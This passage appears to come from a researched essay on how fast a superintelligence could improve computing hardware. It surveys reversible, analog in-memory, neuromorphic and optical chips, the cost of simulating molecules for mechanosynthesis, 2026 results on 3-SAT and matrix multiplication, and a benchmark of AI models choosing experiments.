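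A neural network with a trillion 4-bit parameters contains 4 × 10^12 bits. At 100 square micrometres per bit, it would cover 400 square metres, or nearly 6,000 standard 300-millimetre silicon wafers. The Stockholm group's vortex cell, which is one micrometre square, would reduce this to 4 square metres, or 57 wafers. Conventional memory chips holding the same network fit on a few accelerators.

### A small field that has grown

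Cannell dismissed reversible computing partly because almost nobody worked on it. Frank's history explains why so few did. Through the 1990s and early 2000s, conventional chips improved so fast that a rival would have had to outperform several future generations of them before it made any money. Reviewers at science agencies thought the work too practical to fund, and companies thought it too radical.

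The remark is less true now. Vaire lists Frank and a former leader of Intel Labs' reversible computing team among its staff, and a conference on the subject has met every year since 2009. In September 2026 MIT Technology Review profiled Earley, and Situational Intelligence reposted the profile as *This founder is teaching chips how to recycle (their energy)* (2026). Superconducting logic has its own foundry at Lincoln Laboratory. Still, a startup with a 29% saving on an adder is very small beside the conventional chip industry, and TechRadar doubted that the result would persuade the big data-centre companies to invest.

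Few people have worked on reversible computing, so a lot of easy progress may remain. Frank expected a full switch to require new design tools, hardware languages, processor architectures and software, and to cost well into the billions of dollars over decades. A superintelligence could do much of that work by thinking. It could also test adiabatic CMOS in existing chip plants, which makes adiabatic CMOS the easiest radical alternative to start on. But transistor leakage, resonator losses and the low density of superconducting memory limit the energy savings more than logic design does, and these are problems of materials and manufacturing.

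Frank goes further and argues that reversible computing is the only way to keep improving efficiency indefinitely, since any irreversible technology can beat the best CMOS by only a modest factor. Landauer's principle implies this in the very long run, but the modest factor may be large enough to matter for a takeoff. By the earlier estimate, a device that erased 300 bits per operation at the Landauer limit would be about 250 times more efficient than Ho and colleagues' CMOS ceiling.

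### What neural networks would gain

Neural networks are unusually well suited to reversible hardware. They mostly multiply inputs by stored weights and add the products to a running total. Each multiplication leaves the inputs and weights intact, and subtracting a product restores the previous total, so nothing needs to be erased between steps. The circuit computes a product, adds it, and then undoes the multiplication, which roughly doubles the work. If a 30-bit total accumulates 10,000 products before the circuit clears it, the network erases only 0.003 bits per multiplication. The Landauer limit would then allow about 10^23 multiplications per joule, thousands of times more than the best row of the earlier table, and the circuit would not need Bennett's checkpoints.

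No device comes near that figure, because friction-like losses in the circuits far exceed the energy needed for erasure. AQFP logic gives a more realistic estimate. If a 4-bit multiplication takes a hundred operations, as assumed in the estimates for mechanical logic, it would use about 0.033 femtojoules including refrigeration. That is 3 × 10^16 multiplications per joule, about 2,300 times the peak efficiency of Maia 200 and about six times the CMOS ceiling. Extra gates to keep signals in step would reduce the advantage.

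When arithmetic takes less energy, fetching data also accounts for a larger share of the total. Reading one 4-bit weight from ordinary external memory takes about 20,000 femtojoules, as much as Maia 200 uses for some 270 operations. The superconducting multiplier would have to use each weight 600,000 times before the arithmetic took as much energy as the fetch, so most of its efficiency would be wasted unless the weights were kept in the cold beside it.

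## Analog, in-memory and neuromorphic chips for neural networks

Chips without superconductors can also keep a network's weights next to the circuits that do the arithmetic. In-memory computing chips do the arithmetic inside the memory array that stores the weights. Many of them are analog, meaning they represent a number directly as a voltage, current or charge instead of as a string of bits.

Neural networks suit this hardware unusually well. Mamaluy and colleagues calculate that multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the products takes orders of magnitude more operations than anything else in a model like GPT-3. The weights stay fixed after training, so a chip can store them once and avoid spending energy on fetching them from external memory. The networks also tolerate imprecise arithmetic, as the move to 4-bit numbers shows.

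### Multiplying with Ohm's law

A crossbar array is a grid of wires with a small memory device at every crossing. The conductance G of each device, which measures how easily current flows through it, stands for one weight. The chip applies the inputs to the rows as voltages V. By Ohm's law each device passes a current GV, and the currents add up on the wire at the end of each column:

I_j = G_1j V_1 + G_2j V_2 + … + G_nj V_n.

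For example, if inputs of 0.1 and 0.2 volts meet conductances of 10 and 30 microsiemens, the column carries 1 + 6 = 7 microamps. An array with 256 rows and 256 columns does 65,536 multiplications in one step. Conductances can't be negative, so designers commonly use two devices per weight and subtract one current from the other.

Resistive memory forms or breaks a thin conducting filament. Phase-change memory uses heat to switch a material between a crystal that conducts well and a glassy state that conducts poorly. Other arrays keep the weights in ordinary digital memory cells and add up charge on metal capacitors. *SMART-AIMC* (2026) points out that chip factories already make these capacitors very precisely, which greatly reduces the noise. But the memory cells take up a lot of space on the chip.

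### What precision costs

Thermal motion puts a random voltage of about √(kT/C) on a capacitor with capacitance C. For 1 femtofarad at room temperature, that is 2 millivolts. Each extra bit of precision requires halving the noise, which takes four times the capacitance and therefore four times the energy. Cannell's estimate of a femtojoule for an 8-bit analog multiplication follows the same rule. The energy of a digital multiplier grows much more slowly, roughly with the square of the number of bits. The table uses these rules to scale Cannell's estimate and the CMOS ceiling of Ho and colleagues.

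| Precision | Analog multiplication at the noise limit | Digital operation at the CMOS ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 0.004 fJ | 0.2 fJ |
| 6 bits | 0.06 fJ | 0.5 fJ |
| 8 bits | 1 fJ | 0.8 fJ |
| 10 bits | 16 fJ | 1.3 fJ |

At 4 bits, analog arithmetic could in principle use about one-fiftieth of the energy of the best conventional digital arithmetic, but this advantage is gone at 8 bits. In *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) likewise expect analog circuits to be worth using at low precision and digital ones to scale better at high precision.

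In real circuits, too, energy efficiency falls steeply as precision rises. *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator* (2026) describes an array that does 10^15 operations per joule with 1-bit inputs, 2-bit weights and 1-bit outputs. With 7-bit inputs, 4-bit weights and 7-bit outputs, it does 8.4 × 10^12, about 120 times fewer.

Higher precision can also take more time. Undavalli, Rashed and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum-Entropy Analog Computing Approaching ExaOPS-per-Watt Energy-efficiency at the RF-Edge*, built an analog chip that measures how similar two radio signals are. When they let its circuits settle for 20 nanoseconds, they got 8 bits of precision and 1.8 × 10^15 operations per joule. When they read the answer after 10 picoseconds, they got just over 3 bits and 8 × 10^17 operations per joule. Giving up about five bits therefore made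 the chip 450 times as efficient, or 3.4 times per bit. The chip doesn't run neural networks, and the paper's headline figures count "bit operations", which may not be comparable with whole multiplications.

### Getting the answer out

The rest of the chip is usually digital, so converters have to turn the column currents into bits. A column that adds 256 products of 4-bit numbers can produce more than 57,000 different sums, so recording the sum exactly would take 16 bits. Designers normally record far fewer bits and accept the error. Even so, converters use up to 60% of the energy in current analog in-memory chips, according to *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025).

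A longer column spreads each conversion over more products, but two effects keep arrays small. Doubling a column's length can add a bit to the result, and where noise limits precision, a converter with one more bit takes four times the energy. Long wires also lose voltage, so the devices at the far end receive the wrong input.

The weights are unreliable too. Devices differ from one another, programming rarely sets exactly the intended conductance, and the conductance then drifts. Ulmann and colleagues explain that engineers therefore can't train a network once and copy it to every chip. They have to train or fine-tune it on the hardware that will run it, and may have to recalibrate it later. Writing new weights is slow, takes a lot of energy and gradually wears out resistive memory. A chip that can't keep swapping weights needs a separate place to store every weight in the model.

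### From a fast array to a slightly better chip

Suppose a digital chip uses 100 units of energy on some task, 80 of them on fetching weights and multiplying, and 20 on everything else. An analog array does the first part with a hundredth of the energy:

- multiplying in the array: 0.8 units
- converting signals: 10 units
- everything else: 20 units

The total is 30.8 units, so the 100-fold gain in the array becomes a 3.2-fold gain overall. Making the array another ten times more efficient would raise the overall gain only to 3.3-fold. Halving the energy for conversion and everything else instead would raise it to 6.3-fold.

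IBM's HERMES, a research chip with 64 phase-change arrays, has a similarly modest advantage. Katti and colleagues give its efficiency as 2.5 × 10^12 operations per joule in a precise mode and 9.8 × 10^12 in a less precise one. They list 5.65 × 10^12 for NVIDIA's H100, but that figure relies on skipping zeros. Without skipping, the H100 does about 2.8 × 10^12 8-bit operations per joule, so HERMES is between 0.9 and 3.5 times as efficient. HERMES would probably compare better if IBM had made it with 5-nanometre technology, like the H100, instead of an older 14-nanometre process.

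Analog's lead is larger when circuits of the same generation are compared. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) cites 1.28 × 10^14 operations per joule for analog hardware in a 28-nanometre process and 5 × 10^12 for digital 8-bit arithmetic in a similar process, a 26-fold difference. But the digital figure is for arithmetic circuits, and whole chips also use energy for control and communication, which analog arrays don't eliminate.

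Large models are also hard to store on analog chips. HERMES holds about 4.2 million weights on 144 square millimetres. At that density, a trillion weights would cover 34 square metres, the area of nearly 500 standard wafers. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) notes that earlier analog studies of large language models had covered only models with 1 to 3 billion weights.

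Networks can learn to tolerate some of the noise. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) reports that, on a cluster of 16 analog chips, language models that refine a whole passage over several rounds tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much error in their weights as models that write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Models that refine a whole passage can delay choosing a word until more of the passage is clear.

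### Attention inside the memory

A language model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token. To produce the next token, each attention head compares a new list with all the keys and uses the results to combine the values. Each new token adds more numbers to store, and writing them repeatedly would soon wear out resistive memory.

*Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that computes attention with arrays of gain cells. A gain cell stores a number as charge on a capacitor, which is quick to write but leaks away over about 5 milliseconds in the silicon version. One array multiplies queries by keys and sends the results as pulses of varying length to a second array, which multiplies them by the values. The pulses avoid the need for ordinary analog-to-digital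 converters between the two steps.

The team simulated the circuits but did not build the chip. Its adapted version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, scored within one percentage point of the original on five multiple-choice tests. On a sixth test, predicting the last word of a passage, the adapted model was 27.9% accurate, compared with 32.6% for the original. The simulated attention circuits used 40,000 times less energy than a Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer, and 90,000 times less than an RTX 4090 graphics card.

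Those factors overstate what a data centre would gain. One head uses 6.1 nanojoules per token to do about 262,000 operations, or 4.3 × 10^13 operations per joule, which is only about three times the peak efficiency of Microsoft's Maia 200. The graphics card used around 2 nanojoules per operation, thousands of times more than a busy AI chip, because it was processing a single short text.

But a busy chip would still have to fetch each user's keys and values, since users can't share them. At 5,000 femtojoules per bit, fetching them at 16 bits each would take about 10 microjoules per head, or 1,700 times what the gain-cell design uses. So the design could save a lot of energy, mainly by storing the keys and values where it uses them. A digital chip with enough memory beside its processors would save much of the same energy.

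Either approach needs a lot of silicon. Leroux and colleagues estimate half a square millimetre for one head with 1,024 tokens, assuming a denser kind of gain cell than the one they simulated. A model with 800 such heads and a text of 100,000 tokens would need about 390 square centimetres per user, more than half a wafer. Their energy figures leave out the model's other layers. Digital control uses 4 of the design's 6.1 nanojoules, so even arrays that used no energy would cut the total by only about 30%.

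### Chips that work only when signals arrive

Neuromorphic chips copy features of brains, such as memory next to the processing and units that are inactive most of the time. In a spiking chip, each unit adds up its inputs and sends out a brief pulse when the total passes a threshold. Units that receive no pulses do almost no work. Many of these chips are entirely digital, so they save energy by doing fewer operations rather than by using less energy for each one.

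If 80% of a layer's inputs are zero, the chip can skip 80% of the multiplications and never read the matching weights. Ordinary graphics chips can't easily exploit this, because they fetch memory in blocks and run many calculations in lockstep. The saving is greatest when a chip serves one user. With 32 users whose zeros fall independently, the chance that all of them can skip a given weight is less than 0.1%, so the chip has to read nearly every weight.

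Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, 2025) adapted a language model with 370 million weights to Loihi 2, Intel's digital neuromorphic research chip. They estimate that a system of these chips would use 405 millijoules per token. A Jetson Orin Nano, a small low-power computer, used about 790 millijoules per token to run Qwen2, a conventional model with 500 million weights.

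The model with that twofold advantage was much weaker. Adapted for Loihi, it averaged about 40% on six tests, compared with 51% for Qwen2 and about 33% for guessing. Its weights were also limited to three values, whereas Qwen2 ran with 16-bit numbers.

The comparison with an H100 is even more sensitive to the baseline. The H100 used 10 joules per token when generating text with the same 370-million-weight model, 25 times as much as Loihi 2. But it produced only 13 tokens a second and drew about 135 watts, far below its 700-watt limit, so it must have been idle much of the time. When it read a prompt of 16,000 tokens, which it can process in parallel, it used 0.9 millijoules per token, about a quarter of the 3.7 millijoules Loihi 2 used.

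In *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained the same model to produce more zeros. This cut the multiplications outside its final layer by 80% but lowered its average score from 41.9% to 39.7%. They project that the new model would use 75 millijoules per token on Loihi 2, a further 5.4-fold saving, but they extrapolated this from the earlier figures without running the model on the chip.

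Claims for spiking language models often rest on even less hardware evidence. *BiSpikCLM* (2026) estimates that a spiking model with 125 million weights uses 9.4 millijoules, compared with 126 millijoules for a conventional model. It calculates these figures by counting operations and assigning each one an energy value for a simulated chip. *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (2026) relies on spike counts, but acknowledges that claims about a whole system's energy require measurements on real hardware.

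Even a chip's rated efficiency depends on what its makers count. Katti and colleagues list 1.5 × 10^13 operations per joule for Loihi 2. According to Intel, its Hala Point research system combines 1,152 of these chips, uses at most 2,600 watts and processes over 380 trillion synapses a second. That is about 1.5 × 10^11 synapses per joule, a hundredth of the listed figure. The higher figure probably includes multiplications that the chip skips because a weight or input is zero. If nine in ten weights and nine in ten inputs are zero, the chip performs only one multiplication in a hundred.

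IBM's NorthPole chip puts memory beside conventional digital arithmetic and doesn't use spikes. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it is up to five times as energy-efficient as an H100 at recognising images. This supports the view that keeping memory close to the arithmetic matters more than imitating neurons.

### Light and noise

Optical processors encode numbers in the strength or phase of light and multiply them by making beams interfere. The light itself can use very little energy, but the converters' energy use is again a problem. *Quantization-aware Photonic Homodyne computing for Accelerated Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Simulation* (2026) projects 3 × 10^12 operations per joule with ordinary digital-to-analog converters, about the same as an H100. If future optical converters used almost no energy, the projection would rise to 2 × 10^14.

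The Analog Optical Computer uses light for multiplications and analog electronics for the other steps. *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025) estimates that it could become more than 100 times as efficient as digital hardware at 8-bit precision. This estimate comes from the machine's developers, applies to a scaled-up version, and assumes that AI developers adopt kinds of models that suit it.

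Thermodynamic processors use thermal noise to compute. Some AI models draw random samples, and a circuit that thermal motion switches randomly between states can supply them directly. Ulmann and colleagues describe analog circuits that amplify thermal noise to solve equations with random terms. Mamaluy and colleagues write that networks that tolerate errors could use switches with energies below the 100 kT that reliable logic needs. But current transistors use so much more than 100 kT that engineers can save a lot of energy before reaching that level.

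### What companies sell

The products on the market are mostly digital, and many are meant for small devices. BrainChip launched a plug-in card for its fully digital AKD1500 chip in September 2026 (Mollicone, 2026, *BrainChip Launches AKD1500 PCIe Card For Edge AI Evaluation Everywhere*). In November, Innatera (2026) announced that developers could buy its test hardware through the electronics distributor DigiKey.

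Sparxity, a German company formerly called SpiNNcloud, sells larger systems. It reports 70,000 chips built, 12 racks installed and 30 customers (Peddie, 2026, *Sparxity sells brain-inspired sparse AI systems*). Its SpiNNaker2 chip has 152 small conventional processors and skips work that a model doesn't need. IBM's TrueNorth, a pioneering spiking chip from 2014, has reached end of life.

Katti and colleagues think neuromorphic chips are unlikely to join graphics chips in data-centre racks soon, because they lack the software and the ability to serve many users at once. They think the chips are better suited to sensors and robots, which often run a small model for one user on little power.

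### Training is harder

Training a network means changing its weights many times in tiny steps. If a memory device has 32 distinct levels, a change of a thousandth of its range is too small to store, so a controller has to add up about 30 such changes before it can move the device by one level. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) uses this kind of accumulation to train a small set of additional weights for language models with up to 8 billion parameters, while keeping the original weights fixed. The method is a practical way to adapt a finished model, but it doesn't show that analog arrays could train one from the beginning.

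Backpropagation, the standard training method, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error by passing signals backwards through the network. Small mismatches between analog devices distort these signals. Doing part of the calculation digitally avoids the distortion but requires converters between every pair of layers.

Equilibrium propagation trains a network without a backward pass. The circuit first settles freely into a low-energy state. The trainer then nudges its outputs towards the right answer and lets it settle again. Each weight changes according to the difference between the squared voltages across its device in the two states, which the chip can measure at the device itself. Because the same imperfect devices produce both states, the method adapts to many of their flaws. The wear and energy use caused by writing the weight changes remain problems.

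How much this limits the overall savings depends on how AI companies divide their chips between training and running models. Ulmann and colleagues cite an estimate that running models can account for more than 90% of energy and cost at scale. Mamaluy and colleagues expect training to remain a very large share, because competition pushes companies to keep updating their models.

### How much room this route offers

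The table puts the main comparisons side by side.

| Hardware | What the figure covers | Energy advantage | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| HERMES | whole chip, rated | 0.9–3.5 times | H100, 8-bit, zeros not skipped |
| 28-nanometre analog hardware | 8-bit-equivalent operations | 26 times | digital arithmetic in a similar process |
| Gain-cell attention | simulated circuits, GPT-2 | 90,000 times | RTX 4090 running one text |
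| Loihi 2 | estimated system, 370 million weights | 2 times | Jetson running a stronger model |
| NorthPole | image recognition | up to 5 times | H100 |
| Analog Optical Computer | developers' estimate at scale | over 100 times | digital hardware, 8-bit |

For running models, a gain of about one order of magnitude over digital chips of the same generation seems plausible. Two orders would require signals to pass through many layers without conversion, models that tolerate the accumulated noise, and much less energy for control and communication. For training, it is more reasonable to expect a few-fold gain. These gains don't simply multiply with the 300-fold improvement still possible in conventional chips, because analog arrays would save less energy relative to better digital circuits.

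A superintelligence could remove many of the obstacles through better design. It could plan circuits with fewer conversions between analog and digital, train networks to suit them and write the missing software. It could test the results using capacitor-based arrays, which existing factories can make. Drift, wear and low storage density depend on materials, so fixing them would probably take many rounds of making and measuring devices. Because of thermal noise, each extra bit of precision takes four times the energy, and a designer can avoid this only by using fewer bits or cooling the chip.

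## Whether reasoning and simulation can replace experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even a superintelligence would sometimes have to wait for the physical world. But in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another supplement to their book, they argue that a clever enough mind could also shrink the part of a project that faster thinking leaves untouched, and they list six ways to do so:

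- notice that earlier observations already contain the answer
- find a quicker test that is just as reliable
- run many quick but unreliable tests in parallel
- put several questions into one complicated experiment and untangle the results afterwards
- build devices that run the tests, such as a bacterium that can make every drug on a list and takes instructions by radio
- take the ten best guesses and build something that works whichever is right

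Parallel testing suits chips well because one silicon wafer can carry thousands of slightly different test devices. Suppose a designer wants to find where a device stops working on a scale of 1,024 settings. Testing one device per round and halving the range each time takes ten rounds. Testing 31 at once takes two rounds, because each round narrows the range 32-fold, and testing 1,023 at once takes one. The total number of tests rises from 10 to 62 to 1,023, which is worthwhile if devices are cheap and rounds are slow. Parallel testing helps less when each stage needs a product of the previous one, as on Drexler's path from proteins to diamond. A path with ten such stages needs at least ten rounds, unless the designer gets some stages right without testing.

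### The genome, the eclipse and the satellite clock

Yudkowsky and Soares offer the Human Genome Project as an example of people working on their own bottlenecks. Its planners expected it to take fifteen years and $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and most of the mapping happened in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. Even so, the project took only 13% less time than planned. The faster mapping at the end also relied on new sequencing machines, which someone had to develop and build first. And many machines can read a genome's millions of fragments at once, while the stages of developing a new hardware technology often have to follow one another.

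Their other main example is general relativity. They write that the theory went eight years without a test on new data, until the 1919 eclipse, and that the wait held nothing up because the theory already explained an old puzzle about Mercury's orbit. They are right about Mercury. Astronomers had known since 1859 that its orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and Einstein's equations gave the missing amount with no adjustable parameters. The eight-year figure is less convincing, because Einstein completed the theory in late 1915, three and a half years before the eclipse. The wait was eight years only if counted from 1911, when an earlier version of his reasoning predicted half the correct bending of starlight. An expedition set out to measure the bending in 1914 and would have contradicted that prediction if the war hadn't stopped it.

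Old data settled the question of Mercury because its orbit is simple and astronomers had measured it precisely. Some hardware problems also have plenty of old data, such as resistive memory, on which laboratories have published thousands of papers. An AI that read all of them might find patterns that people have missed. But there are only a few hundred well-documented attempts at mechanosynthesis, made with a few tools.

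The last example is Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that the first GPS satellites carried two clocks, one using Einstein's theory and one not. In fact, a 1977 test satellite had a clock with a correction that engineers could switch on. They ran it uncorrected for about 20 days, found that it gained time almost exactly as Einstein's theory predicts, and then switched the correction on. Designs like this let a builder go ahead without knowing the answer, and chip designers do the same by adding spare circuits and adjustable voltages. But the satellite's designers faced only one question with two possible answers, whereas ten independent yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations of answers. A builder can also prepare only for possibilities that somebody has thought of.

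Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that engineers think much harder before launching a space probe than before changing a piece of software, because launches cost so much. This example shows thought replacing launches rather than experiments, since engineers still test a probe's parts extensively on the ground.

### What it costs to simulate molecules

AIs can learn to control robots entirely in simulation, as Yudkowsky and Soares note, because a computer can calculate the motion of rigid limbs fairly accurately with little computation. Chemical reactions are much harder to simulate. Physicists have known the equation that governs electrons since the 1920s, but because every electron repels every other, solving it exactly requires keeping track of all their possible arrangements at once.

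A coarse description of propane, a molecule with three carbon atoms, has 26 electrons and 23 orbitals (the regions that electrons can occupy). The electrons can be arranged in about 1.3 trillion ways, and an exact calculation that includes them all is close to the largest anyone has done. Adding two electrons and two orbitals multiplies the number of arrangements by about 16.

Chemists therefore use approximations. Density functional theory (DFT) works with the density of the electrons at each point in space instead of their full arrangement. It would be exact if anyone knew the formula for one term in the energy, which chemists have to approximate. Coupled-cluster theory starts by treating each electron as responding only to the average positions of the others, then corrects for pairs and triples of electrons avoiding each other. Its standard version, CCSD(T), is the usual benchmark for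 accuracy.

| Method | Extra cost of a larger system | Practical size | Typical error in a reaction barrier | Gain from a million times more computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFT | 8 times for double the size | hundreds to a few thousand atoms | 0.1–0.4 eV | 100 times the size |
| CCSD(T) | 128 times for double the size | a few dozen atoms | about 0.04 eV, for well-behaved molecules | 7 times the size |
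| Exact, within a chosen set of orbitals | 16 times for two more electrons and orbitals | about 26 electrons | none, apart from the choice of orbitals | about ten more electrons |

These errors matter because reaction rates depend exponentially on the barrier. At room temperature, an error of 0.04 eV changes the predicted rate about fivefold, and an error of 0.2 eV changes it about 2,300-fold. DFT is also inaccurate for electronic properties. Its standard formulas put silicon's band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, at about half the measured value, although formulas that require more computation do better.

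### Designing a tool on a computer

To design a mechanosynthesis tool, a chemist has to calculate how the energy changes as the tool approaches its target, and then do the same for every other reaction that might happen first. When Freitas and Merkle designed their nine diamond-building tools, they used density functional theory on 1,620 structures and found 354 unwanted side reactions. The surface can also rearrange itself, and chemists have to be able to make the tool molecule.

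titotal, who investigated diamondoid bacteria, has also written about the limits of computational chemistry. In the comments, the head of a company trying to build molecular nanotechnology agreed that simulation was too inaccurate for this work. The commenter said that calculations taking days or weeks often failed to match the laboratory, and that some of the reactions Freitas and Merkle had calculated turned out differently when experimenters tried them. AI could speed up the design of large, stiff parts, because simple models of springs and collisions are enough for those. Getting to the first machines would still take years of laboratory work, whoever did the thinking.

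The same commenter claimed that methods accurate enough for mechanosynthesis grow as the seventh power and could handle nothing larger than helium. That is much too pessimistic. The costliest step of CCSD(T) takes about 2 × o^3 × v^4 operations, where o is the number of filled orbitals and v the number of empty ones that the calculation includes. A piece of diamond with 30 carbon atoms, capped with hydrogen, has 78 filled orbitals and needs about 1,300 empty ones:

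2 × 78^3 × 1,300^4 ≈ 2.7 × 10^18 operations.

At its peak speed for 64-bit numbers, one H100 would finish the calculation in about 11 hours. A piece ten times as large would take one H100 nearly 13,000 years, but 100,000 of them would need about seven weeks if they could share the work perfectly. A large AI company could therefore calculate a great many small reaction sites and a few large ones at this level.

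Accuracy is a more serious difficulty than size. CCSD(T) works best when one arrangement of the electrons dominates. When a bond stretches and breaks, as it must in mechanosynthesis, several arrangements can matter equally and the method may fail. Other methods handle a few such electrons well, but the computation they need rises exponentially with the number of those electrons. The experiment by Cowie and colleagues, in which carbon moved from germanium to silicon, shows how small the relevant differences can be. Their estimated bond energies differed by only 0.06 eV, and in the wrong direction to explain the transfer. Better bond energies alone might not have helped, because the outcome also depends on how the bonds respond to being pulled and on the carbon pair folding over.

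titotal's critics answered that the cost of today's methods says little about what a superintelligence could invent. Protein folding is also extremely hard in the worst case, yet AI learned to predict most real structures. The company head replied that protein researchers had a huge archive of measured structures to learn from, while nobody has such an archive for mechanosynthesis. A critic suggested that a superintelligence might find regularities in existing data, prove new simplifications or restrict itself to reactions that are easy to predict.

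Another critic imagined 10,000 of the best scientists and engineers with a billion years to think and 10^30 operations of computing, but no useful experiments. The critic gave them about a 40% chance of working out nanotechnology. The company head gave them none, comparing the task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back. Unlike the number of fingers, what a tool will do can in principle be worked out without looking, because the known equation for electrons determines it. The obstacle is the computing required, and 10^30 operations, if 64-bit, would be enough for over 300 billion of the 30-carbon calculations. The company head objected that this many operations would take the largest supercomputer of the time 30,000 years. Even a millionth of them would be enough for about 370,000 of the calculations.

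Those calculations could also supply some of the missing training data. Neural networks called learned interatomic models are trained on simulations, usually DFT, to predict the forces between atoms, and they run thousands of times faster than the simulations. A public collection released in 2025 contains more than 100 million DFT calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms. A network trained on DFT reproduces DFT's errors, but one trained on more accurate calculations can do better. In 2025 Microsoft researchers trained a new DFT formula mainly on high-accuracy energies of small molecules, which reduced its error in predicting the energy needed to pull such molecules apart to about 0.04 eV.

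The critics therefore have the better case about which tool reaction to try, because a superintelligence could probably discard most bad designs before anyone made them. The company head is more persuasive about the laboratory as a whole. Contamination, unexpected defects and molecules that land on the surface upside down can all spoil a reaction that works in simulation, and a simulation includes these problems only if the designer already knows to add them.

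### The theorems of autumn 2026

The company head also said at one point that it was provable that no method whose computing time grows more slowly than the cube or fourth power could be accurate in all relevant cases. When pressed for the proof, they instead cited weak attractions between molecules that standard DFT leaves out, which chemists now often add a correction for. Beliefs about how hard a problem is deserve some caution, because in autumn 2026 AI systems overturned two of the best known, one too pessimistic about what computers can do and the other too optimistic.

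The pessimistic belief was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three variables. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, for some constant c > 0. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that this is false. The exponent in its algorithm's running time grows roughly as n log log n/√(log n), which is eventually smaller than any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, which one of the company's Claude models discovered.

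This result does not make any molecule easier to simulate. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result also gives nothing new for problems such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Finding the lowest energy of a general system of electrons is probably harder still, since even checking a proposed answer may require a quantum computer.

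The refutation removes a reason for thinking that certain problems must take exponential time. Many proofs that such problems are hard assumed the hypothesis, so those proofs no longer support their conclusions, though Fortnow notes that the conclusions may still be true.

The other theorem is about multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The ordinary method takes about n^3 operations for tables with n rows, and many researchers expected that better methods could bring the exponent down to 2. OpenAI proved in October that the exponent can come down to 9/4, and in November that it can go no lower. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives a more direct proof of the October result, with an explicit multiplication method.

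This theorem is more relevant to chemistry, because DFT's cubic cost comes mostly from matrix operations. For enormous systems, a tenfold increase in size could in principle take about 180 times as much work instead of 1,000. The costliest step of CCSD(T) also consists of matrix products, and dividing it into square blocks would lower its exponent from 7 to 6.25. But an exponent describes growth only for sufficiently large matrices and leaves out constant factors, which can be huge. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Maier (2026) therefore expects no change in practical computing.

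The lower limit of 9/4 also doesn't stop chemists from finding faster simulations. In insulators such as diamond, distant electrons affect one another very little, and some DFT programs already use this to make computing time grow only in proportion to the number of atoms. These gains come from knowing something about the material, and titotal's critics expect a superintelligence to exploit such knowledge too.

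### Choosing fewer experiments

If an AI still has to run experiments, it can save time by choosing them well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The AI proposed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it on a single H100, and the AI used the result to choose the next one. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, and the best human attempt at each task served as the standard for comparison.

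Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

Because the experiments ran one after another, this directly measures how much good choices can shorten a series of tests. If the same factor applied to hardware, four years of physical work would fall to about 21 months. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments, its efficiency rose by 38%, although the confidence interval includes no gain. An AI that can reliably predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it, and they also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments.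 The best predictions were about halfway between guessing that the score would stay the same and the limit set by random variation.

However, the tasks are much tidier than hardware research. Scoring usually took less than ten minutes and had little noise. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or more, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The strongest human attempts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, which Fable 5.1, one of the best models, rarely checked. Measuring this variation matters a great deal for a new memory device, because two copies of the same design often behave differently.

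None of the 540 submissions that were classified contained a component missing from the existing literature. Most of the more efficient attempts combined known methods. The human submissions contained no new components either, so the lack of novelty may be due more to the tasks than to the models. But replacing silicon would probably require some inventions as well as good combinations of known methods.

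### Predictions that laboratories have checked

AlphaFold is still the clearest case of a computer replacing laboratory measurements. In a blind contest in 2020, the organisers compared its predicted protein structures with ones that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its typical error was about 0.1 nanometres, less than the length of a chemical bond. AlphaFold has since made many experiments unnecessary, but it learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had measured over five decades. Measuring those structures again would cost about $17 billion, at roughly $100,000 each.

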